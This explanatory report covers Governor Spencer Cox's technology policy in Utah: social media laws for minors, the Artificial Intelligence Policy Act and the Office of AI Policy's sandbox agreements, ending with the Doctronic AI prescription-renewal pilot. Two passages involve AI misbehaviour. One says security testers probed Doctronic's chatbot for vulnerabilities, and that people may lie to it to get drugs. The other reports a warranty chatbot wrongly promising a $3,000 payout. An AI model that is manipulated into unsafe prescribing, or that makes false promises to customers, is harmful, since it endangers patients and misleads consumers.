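# Governor Spencer Cox and Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act and Office of AI Policy

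## Who is Spencer Cox, and why did Utah take up AI regulation early?

The Utah Legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (the Act), S.B. 149, in March 2024, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it the same month. The Act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), a unit of the state's Department of Commerce that studies AI, advises the Legislature and can give a company temporary, supervised relief from a state rule. Cox promotes the arrangement as a model for other states. His advocacy matters outside Utah because Congress has passed no general AI law, and because he is a Republican who has opposed attempts in a Republican-led Washington to stop states from writing their own AI laws.

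Such a bar would work through federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state statute, and Congress can also prevent states from legislating in an entire field. The Office's power to relax rules is based on the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time and under supervision. Financial regulators ran sandboxes for new payment and lending products before states tried them for AI.

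Cox is a lawyer from the small town of Fairview who worked for his family's telecommunications company and held local office before he entered the Utah House of Representatives in 2013. He became lieutenant governor later that year, was elected governor in 2020, took office in January 2021 and won a second term in 2024. A Utah governor can sign or veto bills, propose a budget, issue executive orders and appoint department heads, but cannot write statutes. Voters separately elect the attorney general, who represents the state in court. Cox therefore influences technology mostly through the Legislature and the Department of Commerce, which Margaret Woolley Busse leads as executive director. The department includes the Division of Consumer Protection, which was fighting social media companies before the Office of AI Policy existed.

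### The laws on minors' accounts

In March 2023 Cox signed the Utah Social Media Regulation Act. It would have barred anyone under 18 from holding an account without a parent's permission and barred companies from showing advertisements to minors, according to MediaPost's *Utah Asks Court To Reinstate Social Media Restrictions*. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and X, sued in December 2023, and a group of Utah residents sued the next month. The Legislature repealed the law in its 2024 session, before any ruling, and passed two statutes in its place.

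One of them, H.B. 464, lets minors and their parents sue a social media company over harm to a minor's mental health. The other is S.B. 194, the Minor Protection in Social Media Act. According to the US District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), it would require companies to estimate the age of every Utah account holder with at least 95% accuracy. On minors' accounts, companies would have to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications, and set privacy to the maximum. Loosening those privacy settings would require a parent's consent. Each violation could cost up to $2,500.

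In its challenge to S.B. 194, NetChoice argued that Utah's limits on engagement features were overridden by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Chief Judge Robert Shelby rejected that argument in July 2024, finding no conflict between the two laws, as Axios' *Judge tosses part of social media giants' lawsuit over Utah age rules* (2024) reported. NetChoice also argued that the law violated the First Amendment, and on September 10, 2024, three weeks before the law's start date, Shelby issued a preliminary injunction on that ground. He credited the state with an "earnest desire" to protect young people but treated the law as a regulation of speech based on content, which a state can defend only by meeting a very demanding test.

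Utah appealed to the Tenth Circuit, which heard argument on November 20, 2025. The two sides argued over the law's definition of a social media service, which depends on whether account holders can interact socially. Welsch, in *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors*, reports that the state's lawyer said the definition tests a site's structure, whatever people discuss there. Judge Jerome Holmes was not sure that structure and content could be separated so neatly, since a structural test can still capture content. In June 2026, Loeb & Loeb's law firm survey, *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), listed the hearing but no decision, with the injunction still in place. The survey also describes H.B. 464 as blocked, which is probably a mistake, because Shelby's order concerns S.B. 194, the only one of the two replacement laws that the residents challenged in their complaint,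 FIRE's *First Amended Complaint* (2024).

Other appeals courts have recently ruled against NetChoice. The Sixth Circuit threw out an injunction against Ohio's parental consent law in June 2026. On October 15 the Eleventh Circuit ruled for Georgia, which requires parental consent for users under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that the judges found NetChoice had not supplied the evidence needed to weigh the law's unconstitutional applications against its legitimate ones. Utah's appeal now looks stronger than it did in 2024, although neither ruling binds the Tenth Circuit and district courts blocked laws in Virginia and Arkansas earlier in the year.

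A later law, which Cox signed in March 2025, moved the age check from the social media company to the app store. It requires stores to verify a user's age category and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. When another trade group sued, the Legislature removed the state's power to enforce the law and left enforcement to private lawsuits. The parties then agreed to drop the case. Most of the law takes effect on May 6, 2027, according to Loeb & Loeb.

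### The lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and Snap

While its new statutes stalled, Utah also sued social media companies under an older consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive and unconscionable business practices. The state argues in the Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* that the same standards apply online as offline. By this reasoning, a company that designs a product to keep children using it compulsively, and tells parents it is safe, breaks the law regardless of what users post. Utah sued TikTok on October 10, 2023 and Meta two weeks later. It sued TikTok again in June 2024, over the sexual exploitation of minors through live streaming, and Snap on June 30, 2025.

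The Meta case ended first. In late August 2026, the company reached a $12.2 billion settlement with Utah, 46 other states and four territories. Utah will receive $212 million over ten years, according to the governor's office (The Salt Lake Tribune, *What Utah will get from massive settlement over social media addiction claims*, 2026). The changes to Meta's products may matter more. Subject to court approval, Meta must verify ages under annual outside audits, set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and silence notifications during school hours (TechBuzz News, 2026). The settlement thus includes several measures that Shelby had stopped Utah from requiring by law, but it binds only Meta.

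The other suits continue. A state judge has set a June 7, 2027 trial on the claim that TikTok knowingly made its features addictive, according to MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026). Snap sued the state in federal court to halt Utah's case against it, but a judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state proceedings, as Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reported. Utah's case against Snap also involves AI, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it as a suit over the release of "experimental AI technology" to young users.

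### The Digital Choice Act

The Digital Choice Act, H.B. 418 of 2025, addresses competition among social media companies. People stay on a service they dislike because their friends and old posts are there, so the law requires companies to let users transfer their personal data to a rival. This data includes what the law calls the social graph, meaning a person's connections, posts and reactions. Companies must use an open protocol, a public technical standard free of licence fees and patents, and must keep sharing the data between services if the user wants. The House passed the bill 64 to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center.

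Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, followed it with the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026). Users will be able to move only part of their data, and other people must consent before their data is moved as part of someone else's social graph. Companies will not be penalized for temporary outages and need not accept incoming data, which weakens the scheme somewhat, since a user can leave with a social graph that no large rival will take. Accounts differ on whether the law is already in force. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the amendments postpone its start to July 1, 2027. The codified text of the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) shows the original version taking effect on July 1, 2026 and the amended version replacing it a year later. The code seems more reliable, because the amending bill does not take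 effect until 2027.

### The argument about harm to children

Cox's argument starts from what the companies knew. After juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in March 2026, he said the platforms "understood the risks and chose not to act", according to KSL's *Gov. Cox*. A company that earns more the longer a child stays on its platform has little reason to shorten that time, and if it does so alone, it loses the time to rivals. The Meta settlement is some evidence of this loss to rivals, because Meta owes a further sum only if platforms such as Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept matching terms, so that it does not compete at a disadvantage.

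On this view, parents can't solve the problem alone either. The Legislature found that the services give them too few tools for oversight, and that the state already regulates cars, medicines and children's products because of the risks to minors. In its appeal, Utah compared autoplay and endless scrolling to nicotine in tobacco and to the design of casinos. If the comparison holds, limiting those features is product safety regulation and leaves teenagers free to read and say what they like. Cox makes a similar distinction for AI. In December 2025 he told technology executives that government should not dictate how they develop it, but that a sexualized chatbot offered to a child is the government's business (Cabrera, 2025, *'States must act'*).

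Free speech has been the most effective objection in court. Minors have First Amendment rights, and S.B. 194 would have limited whom they could reach. Jessica Christensen, one of the residents who sued, escaped a polygamous family at 15 and now hears through social media from people trying to leave abusive homes. Under the law's default settings, a minor could message her only if their accounts were already connected, directly or through one shared contact. Lifting that limit would require consent from a parent, who might be the person the minor wants to escape. Shelby dismissed the residents' claims because they had not shown standing to sue, so he never ruled on how much this example should count. The state can reply that restricting autoplay and notifications silences nobody. That is a fairly good defense of those restrictions but a much weaker defense of the limits on messaging and on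 who can see a minor's posts.

Age checks raise a separate privacy problem. A service has to check adults to identify minors, and a user whom the system misclassifies would have to submit documents to prove their age. NetChoice objects that this creates new stores of sensitive data. S.B. 194 offers some protection by restricting the collection and sale of minors' data and presuming that the company will keep their information confidential. But the presumption has an exception for sharing that is necessary to establish age, and it does not cover adults. The outside audits in the Meta settlement address the privacy problem more directly, if they turn out to be rigorous.

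Whether social media causes the harm is also disputed. Utah's brief pointed to a correlation over time between the spread of the internet and rising depression, self-harm and suicide among the young. The Legislature itself found that heavy use "has been linked to" anxiety, depression and isolation. In *social media bans*, a set of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick reports that the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers argues that banning children from social media would hurt their mental health more than it helped. Odgers also notes that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows, although those trends could coexist with harm from Instagram. In passages that NetChoice quotes from the ruling, Shelby questioned whether the law would advance the state's aims and noted that parental controls and web filters already exist.

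The March 2026 verdicts do not settle what social media does to teenagers in general, because neither jury had to decide that. The California jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to one young woman, and the New Mexico case was about consumer protection and predators. Cox's best reply is that Utah's lawsuits don't depend on the answer either, because a company can mislead parents about a risk whose size researchers still dispute. A law that covers every minor in the state depends much more on the claim that social media harms teenagers in general.

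### A year at the National Governors Association

Cox chaired the National Governors Association from July 2023 to July 2024, while much of this was under way. The association, a bipartisan body of state and territorial governors, lobbies the federal government for its members and helps them compare policies, but it cannot make law. Each chair picks a theme for the year, and Cox chose "Disagree Better", a campaign to get politicians and citizens to argue without contempt.

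AI was at most a small part of that year's public programme. Cox took the AI steps he is known for from those months in his role as governor of Utah. The state adopted a policy on generative AI in late 2023, he signed the Act in March 2024, and the Office opened that July, as his term as chair was ending. Government Technology's *Utah Launches Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* quotes a post in which he promised to support AI's growth "while taking data privacy and security threats seriously".

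### What Utah's leaders took from social media

Busse has made the link between social media and AI most plainly. "We haven't really solved the social media problem, and now we have this," she said during the 2026 legislative session, in an interview for KSL's *The trust factor*. She thought generative AI companies were adopting the business model that had made social media bad, collecting personal data and making money from it. She also feared that if the public did not come to trust AI, there would be a "massive backlash" and Utah would lose the technology's benefits along with its harms. At the state's AI summit in December 2025, Cox described how he had gone from early optimism about technology to believing that the platforms had been allowed to "strip mine our souls".

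Both accounts date from well after the Act passed, and hindsight may have shaped them. When the Office opened in 2024, Cox and Busse talked more about innovation. In KSL's *'Trust in technology'*, Busse listed three aims: to foster innovation, protect the public, and observe and learn. Cox said the model was "not just government versus the innovators" but officials and companies working out the rules together. The two explanations are compatible, though. Utah had regulated social media after the products and their business models were entrenched, and it learned much of what it knew about them through subpoenas and lawsuits. The Office let the state see AI products earlier. A company that wanted to try something an old statute forbade, or left unclear, could ask for a temporary arrangement, and in return the state would collect data on how the product worked before the Legislature wrote permanent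 rules. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, who came from the faculty of Brigham Young University, chose to look first at people confiding in chatbots about their mental health, a subject close to the state's earlier fight over social media.

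## What does the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act require, and what powers does it give the Office?

S.B. 149 created the Office and set rules for businesses that use generative AI to interact with the public. The Division of Consumer Protection enforces those rules. Lawmakers have amended the law's two parts separately since 2024, and only the part on the Office has an expiry date.

### Liability and disclosure in the 2024 law

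The Utah Legislature's enrolled bill, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), defines AI broadly for the Office's work, as any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a physical or virtual setting, which would include a spam filter. The consumer rules apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover a telephone menu with recorded answers. The bill defined generative AI as a system that is trained on data, interacts with a person through text, audio or images, and produces unscripted, humanlike output with little or no human oversight.

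Under the liability rule, a company that the Division accuses of violating a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or contributed to the violation. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* describes the kind of case the rule is meant for. Robert Brown asked his home warranty company for a payout after his air conditioner failed, and he received a message promising $3,000. When the money didn't come, a company representative told him that a week-old chatbot had written the message and was confusing a lot of people. The company paid only after KSL's reporter contacted it.

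The rule would stop that company from giving the state the same excuse, but the state would still have to prove a violation. A supplier commits one of the deceptive practices listed in Utah law only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally". Brown's warranty company apparently knew what its chatbot was promising, but a company that didn't know could dispute that it had acted that way.

The bill set different disclosure duties for ordinary businesses and for people in regulated occupations, which are those that require a licence or state certification from the Department of Commerce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* gives accountants, psychologists and nurses as examples. An ordinary business had to reveal that a customer was dealing with AI only if the customer asked, a duty that the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Utah to Require Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence* calls "reactive".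 People in regulated occupations had to tell clients without being asked, either aloud at the start of a spoken conversation or by electronic message before a written one. The bill also made clear that nobody could use AI to get around the licence requirement.

The Division's director can fine a violator up to $2,500 per violation without going to court. If the Division sues, a judge can impose fines up to the same limit, order the conduct to stop, and make the company hand over the money it earned from the violation, which can go to the people it injured. A company that loses also pays the state's legal and investigative costs, and it can be fined up to $5,000 each time it violates an order.

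Another section, in the criminal code, lets a court convict someone who commits an offense with the aid of generative AI, or who intentionally prompts or otherwise causes the AI to commit one. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) treated this as closing a gap. The section creates no new crime, and prosecutors could probably have charged most such people anyway, since using a tool to commit fraud is still fraud. The bill also amended Utah's privacy law so that its rules on personal data don't cover synthetic data, which is generated by algorithms and contains no personal data.

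### How S.B. 226 narrowed the disclosure duties

Cox signed S.B. 226 on March 27, 2025, and it took effect on May 7 (Rosenkoetter, 2025, *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*). The bill replaced the 2024 section on disclosure and liability with a new chapter (Utah Legislature, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments*). The liability rule and the fines did not change.

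An ordinary business now has to tell customers whether they are dealing with a human or AI only if they make a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. Professionals have to disclose AI use without being asked only in a "high-risk" interaction. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or if it gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. Financial, legal, medical and mental health advice all count, and the Division can add other uses by rule. The bill also created a safe harbor that bars the Division from taking action over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

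Suppose an accountant offers clients a chatbot, and a client asks it which records to keep for a tax return. Under the 2024 rules, the accountant had to disclose the AI before the exchange began if the chatbot was providing part of the accounting service. Under the 2025 rules, a general answer needs no notice. But if the chatbot then asks for the client's income or recommends a particular deduction, the interaction is high-risk, and the accountant should have given written notice before it started. An accountant who can't predict where a conversation will go is therefore safer disclosing every time. A client's remark that the answers sound canned might have counted as prompting a disclosure in 2024. It probably doesn't today, although asking outright whether a person is there still does.

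The 2025 bill weakened the law's disclosure requirements. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* and Gluck (2025), in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, both say the bill weakened the law, while KSL reported that it strengthened it. The bill requires up-front disclosure from individuals who provide services in a regulated occupation. KSL reported incorrectly that this duty applies to any chatbot giving legal, financial or medical advice. A general-purpose chatbot with no licensed professional behind it has to identify itself only when a customer asks, and only in connection with a consumer transaction.

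S.B. 226 also narrowed the definition of generative AI to systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. The section on AI-aided crimes now uses this definition, as Counsel Stack's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. That section may therefore not cover someone who commits fraud with an image generator, though the law against fraud still applies.

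### Is disclosure much protection?

One criticism is that the disclosure rules were weak from the start, and that S.B. 226 weakened them further by reducing the occasions on which a professional has to disclose the use of AI. Customers have to suspect that they are talking to a machine before they ask, and fewer will suspect it when the chatbot is more convincing. Those who learn that it is software still can't tell whether its advice is any good. A fine of $2,500 is also trivial for a large company.

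The law protects consumers in ways beyond disclosure. Katie Hass, who directs the Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deception in Utah, and that customers can complain to the Division if a company refuses to honor what its chatbot promised. Professionals must meet every requirement of their occupation when they work through AI. Fines apply per violation, so if each conversation counts separately, the fines for a thousand conversations could total $2.5 million. The chapter now in force, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also preserves people's other legal remedies. The safe harbor gives companies a reason to label their chatbots for everyone, including customers who would never have asked.

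This reply is fairly convincing when a business deceives a customer or a professional gives careless advice, but much less so when a chatbot openly identifies itself as AI, breaks no consumer statute and still gives harmful advice. The Legislature seems to have accepted this for mental health, since it passed a separate law on mental health chatbots, H.B. 452, in the same session.

### How a company gets an agreement

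The Office's main power is to sign regulatory mitigation agreements, temporary contracts that let a company use an AI product despite a state law or rule that might impede it. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the contract can give the company a cure period (time to fix a violation before being penalized), reduce civil fines, or set other terms suited to the product. The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also lists outright exemptions as a form of relief.

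These agreements are part of the learning laboratory, the Office's research programme. The Office chooses which AI topics to study, known as its learning agenda, and may consult agencies, companies and universities when choosing. Before November 30 each year, it reports its findings, its agreements and any laws it recommends to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreements are mainly meant to gather evidence for such changes to the law.

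Anyone who uses or wants to use AI technology in Utah can apply. The Office has published an eight-step process for healthcare products. The applicant first has an informal conversation with the Office, then submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets with the Office to discuss it. Next, the applicant writes an extended proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, and outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience assess it. After a second meeting, the Office tries the product and looks for ways to make it fail. The parties then negotiate and sign the contract. The Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024) also required applicants to pay an application fee and an annual fee, and allowed the Office to turn them down for any lawful reason.

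To be eligible, the applicant must demonstrate five things:

1. It has the technical expertise to develop, implement, and use or supervise the technology responsibly.
2. It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
3. The technology offers potential substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the identified risks of relaxed enforcement.
4. It has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks.
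5. Risk assessments support the limits on the test's scale, scope and duration.

The third test requires only that the "potential" benefits "may" outweigh the risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* paraphrases it as requiring that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. The Office may hold applicants to that higher standard, but the statute doesn't require it to.

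The Office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs, which gives that agency a veto. The agency is most often the Division of Professional Licensing. Like the Office, the division is part of the Department of Commerce, so its signature is a somewhat less independent check than an outside agency's.

Every agreement must specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, the disclosures the company must make to consumers, and the reporting the Office needs for its audits. The Office must audit the company regularly while the agreement lasts. For healthcare products, it expects data reports and a review meeting every month, with a fuller report each quarter. It also expects a quarterly public report comparing how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI with how often they disagree with one another. The comparison is useful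 because a 5% disagreement rate means little unless readers know how often two doctors would disagree on the same cases.

The company stays subject to every legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify. If it breaks the law or the agreement, the Office can remove it immediately, and the usual civil and criminal penalties apply. The Office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The company has no property right in taking part, so it would struggle to argue that the state had taken its property. The state does not endorse the product by signing an agreement, and it accepts no liability for what the company does. According to the Office, the relief covers only enforcement by state agencies, so a patient injured by a product can still sue for malpractice.

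A first demonstration period can last up to 12 months. A company that wants to continue must ask at least 30 days before the period ends, and the Office must answer before it expires.

### What H.B. 320 changed

In 2026 the Legislature rewrote much of this procedure in H.B. 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*. The House passed it 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0, according to the Better Utah Institute. Cox signed it on March 18, and it took effect on May 6.

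Its main addition is the joint interpretation agreement, in which a company, the Office and the regulator settle in writing how a provision applies to the company's product. This is for companies that need to know whether an old rule applies to them more than they need an exemption from it. A company might not know, for instance, whether software may do the first reading of a record that a professional has to review. The eligibility tests, audits and time limits are the same as for regulatory mitigation. But the statute does not make the agreed interpretation binding on a court in a private lawsuit, so the company probably gets certainty only about the public bodies that signed.

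H.B. 320 also let the judiciary, state-funded schools and universities, and local governments sign agreements. Previously, only state agencies could sign them alongside the Office. The change matters particularly for legal services, because the Utah Supreme Court governs the practice of law and no executive agency could have relaxed its rules.

The bill allowed two 12-month extensions where the 2024 law allowed one. The longest possible test thus rose from 24 months to 36.

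The bill added some oversight requirements and removed others. It made regular audits a statutory duty, added consumer disclosures and audit reporting to the terms required in agreements, and required the Office to include its agreements in the annual report. It changed one of the learning laboratory's purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI to encouraging its "responsible deployment". But it repealed a section that required participants to retain records and to report immediately any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. It also removed the Office's duty to set benchmarks with participants. The 2024 law required each agreement to set geographic limits and limits on the number and types of users, but the current text makes those limits optional.

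The Office can still put all of these protections into a contract. For example, it requires companies whose AI diagnoses and treats patients to report severe adverse events within 24 hours. But the public now depends less on minimum terms set by law and more on how well the Office negotiates each agreement.

### What the Act does not do

The Act sets no safety duties for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. MultiState's *Utah AI Policy Overview* finds that the state's AI laws do not create a comprehensive framework for developing and deploying AI. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to people in Utah has to follow the consumer rules, but those rules concern what the chatbot tells customers and whether it discloses that it is AI. Agreements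 with the Office are voluntary, and a developer that needs no relief from a state rule has little reason to seek one. A separate 2026 bill, H.B. 286, addressed frontier developers.

The Office cannot waive federal law either. Health privacy law still applies under its agreements, and the US Food and Drug Administration keeps its authority over medical products, software and devices. A company with Utah's permission for a medical product could therefore still need the federal agency's permission.

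The Office also cannot rewrite a state rule. An agreement changes how the rule applies to one company and one product for a limited time, and does not cover a competitor with an identical product. Only the Legislature, or the responsible agency through rulemaking, can change the rule permanently for everyone.

### When the Office's powers expire

S.B. 149 scheduled the Office's chapter for repeal on May 1, 2025, a year after the law took effect. S.B. 226 moved the date to July 1, 2027, as did S.B. 332, a companion bill the Utah Legislature (2025) passed in the same session. H.B. 320 did not change it. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), a list that legislative staff presented on April 16, 2026, still shows the chapter ending on July 1, 2027 unless lawmakers act in the 2027 General Session. The list includes the chapter among provisions that lapse without a required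 review, so no committee has to examine the Office's record before it expires.

The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists only Chapter 72 for repeal, which contains the Office, the learning laboratory and both kinds of agreement. The disclosure duties and the liability rule, which are in Chapter 77, would remain, as would the section on AI-aided crimes in the criminal code. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests a broader repeal, describing the extension as keeping the Act's provisions, including disclosure, in effect until July 2027. Lawmakers would still need to amend Chapter 77, because it takes its definition of AI technology from Chapter 72.

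The repeal date also limits what H.B. 320 gave companies. A company that signed its first agreement in May 2026 could in principle keep testing until May 2029. Unless legislators vote to renew the chapter, the Office would lose its authority over that test less than two months into the second year.

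## What has the Office allowed companies to test, and what has it learned?

The Office has signed regulatory mitigation agreements with at least seven companies, all in health. Clinical care is among the most heavily regulated work in Utah, and the Office sees a wide gap between what AI tools can now do in that field and what its rules anticipated.

| Company | Date | What the agreement allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
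| ElizaChat | 2024 | Offering schools a mental wellness app for teenagers, with 30 days to correct a violation before the state penalizes it |
| Dentacor | 2025 | Testing whether dental hygienists using AI can make certain diagnoses without a dentist |
| Doctronic | October 2025, announced January 2026 | Renewing about 190 common drugs |
| Legion Health | By April 2026 | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs |
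| August AI | By October 2026 | Renewing existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | By October 2026 | Diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams and gels for it |
| Expect Fitness | By October 2026 | Postpartum physical therapy, including assessments, symptom screening and exercises |

The Office has granted bolder regulatory relief over time. The Utah Department of Commerce announced ElizaChat's agreement as the Office's first, and it gave the company little more than time to fix its mistakes. The dental project would move some decisions from a dentist to a hygienist with software, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic's program was the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription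 Medication Renewals* (2026). The acne and postpartum pilots followed in October 2026, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. By then, two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Doctronic.

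### How an AI refill works

A patient opens Doctronic's refill website, confirms their identity and that they live in Utah, picks a drug and pays $4. The chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains.

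The AI can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A new drug, or a change in dose or frequency, still requires a physician. Doctronic's list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Office, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Legion's pilot also excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

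Every refill agreement defines cases that the AI must hand to a person. These include signs that a condition is getting worse, a mismatch in the patient's identity or records, and any safety concern. Patients can also ask for a human without giving a reason. The Office's summary of the Legion agreement adds suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician licensed in Utah, in person or by video.

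Each prescription carries the name and licence of a physician whom the company employs. That physician approves either the refill itself or the protocol that the AI follows. Under a protocol, the named physician may never see the request. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. For Legion, the state has waived certain enforcement actions by the Division of Professional Licensing over the use of AI to authorize renewals.

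### How physicians step back

Physician review decreases in stages, as in Legion's agreement. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Legion can move to the next stage only if physicians accept more than 98% of the AI's decisions, which allows at most 4 disagreements. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review the cases afterward, and the acceptance rate must exceed 99%, which allows at most 9 disagreements. After that, physicians review a random sample each month.

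The first threshold is a fairly weak test. If physicians see no harm in 250 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would disagree with physicians in 4 or fewer of 250 cases about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail over the next 1,000 cases, but by then patients would be getting refills that no physician had checked beforehand.

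An agreement rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Refusing a refill that a doctor would have granted is an inconvenience, but renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped taking can be dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring separate agreement rates for requests the AI accepts and requests it denies.

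### What Doctronic's results show

About three months after the launch, the Office had received two monthly reports. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and its AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases, but it had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

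The state published five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had some reason to be generous. Even so, 91% is well below the 98% that Legion needs to leave its first stage.

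Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes the latest figures. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data from the state, and the radio station KUER published it in October. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. Calculating an error rate would require the number of renewals reviewed. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. The state is now checking the company's figures with help from 10 volunteer clinicians.

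The low completion rate may mean that the AI is properly cautious and passes many cases to doctors, or that many patients give up or fall outside the rules. Either way, the pilot has so far saved less work than the idea of an automatic refill suggests. The numbers are also not enough to determine how safe AI refills would be for Utahns in general, since people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who don't. The Office has acknowledged this problem.

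Doctronic does not appear to have left its first phase, in which a physician approves every refill. To advance, it had to reach 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, and it had not met that requirement by late April, according to Deseret News (2026). If only renewals completed by the AI count, at most two classes could have reached 250 by the end of September. The Office must also approve the move to the next phase.

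It is less clear whether the Office has extended the pilot. The Office says the pilot runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that continuing it would take a new decision. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running in November 2026, which suggests an extension. But the contract lasts 12 months from signing, and the state's medical board dates the agreement to January 6, 2026. If that date is right, the original term would not end until January 2027. The Office was due to give legislators its findings on healthcare AI in its annual report, before the end of November 2026.

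### The Medical Board's call to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, a panel of physicians and physician assistants, learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it was live. In March the board's chair, Alan Smith, said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision and that someone should check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps refilling without that check may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

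The state refused. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, replied in a letter that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They said a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The Department of Commerce also said the law did not require it to consult the board. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that the letter did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions.

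The reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger but a poor one to the board's wider objection, because the pilot is meant to reach a stage where physicians no longer review each refill in advance.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) soon joined the board in backing suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the state had waived its own checks while the US Food and Drug Administration was taking a hands-off approach to AI. He feared that a badly designed pilot would harm patients and produce poor data. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the federal agency's permission.

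Michelle Mello of Stanford raised a different concern in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, published by the university's Freeman Spogli Institute. She pointed out that patients who renew by chatbot lose the chance for preventive care that a refill visit provides. She also criticized the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation.

Outside security testers who deliberately tried to make Doctronic's AI misbehave also reported potential vulnerabilities. The Office replied that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But the assurance about typical users doesn't cover people who lie to the chatbot to get a drug, and many other drugs can hurt someone who shouldn't take them.

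### What the AI cannot see

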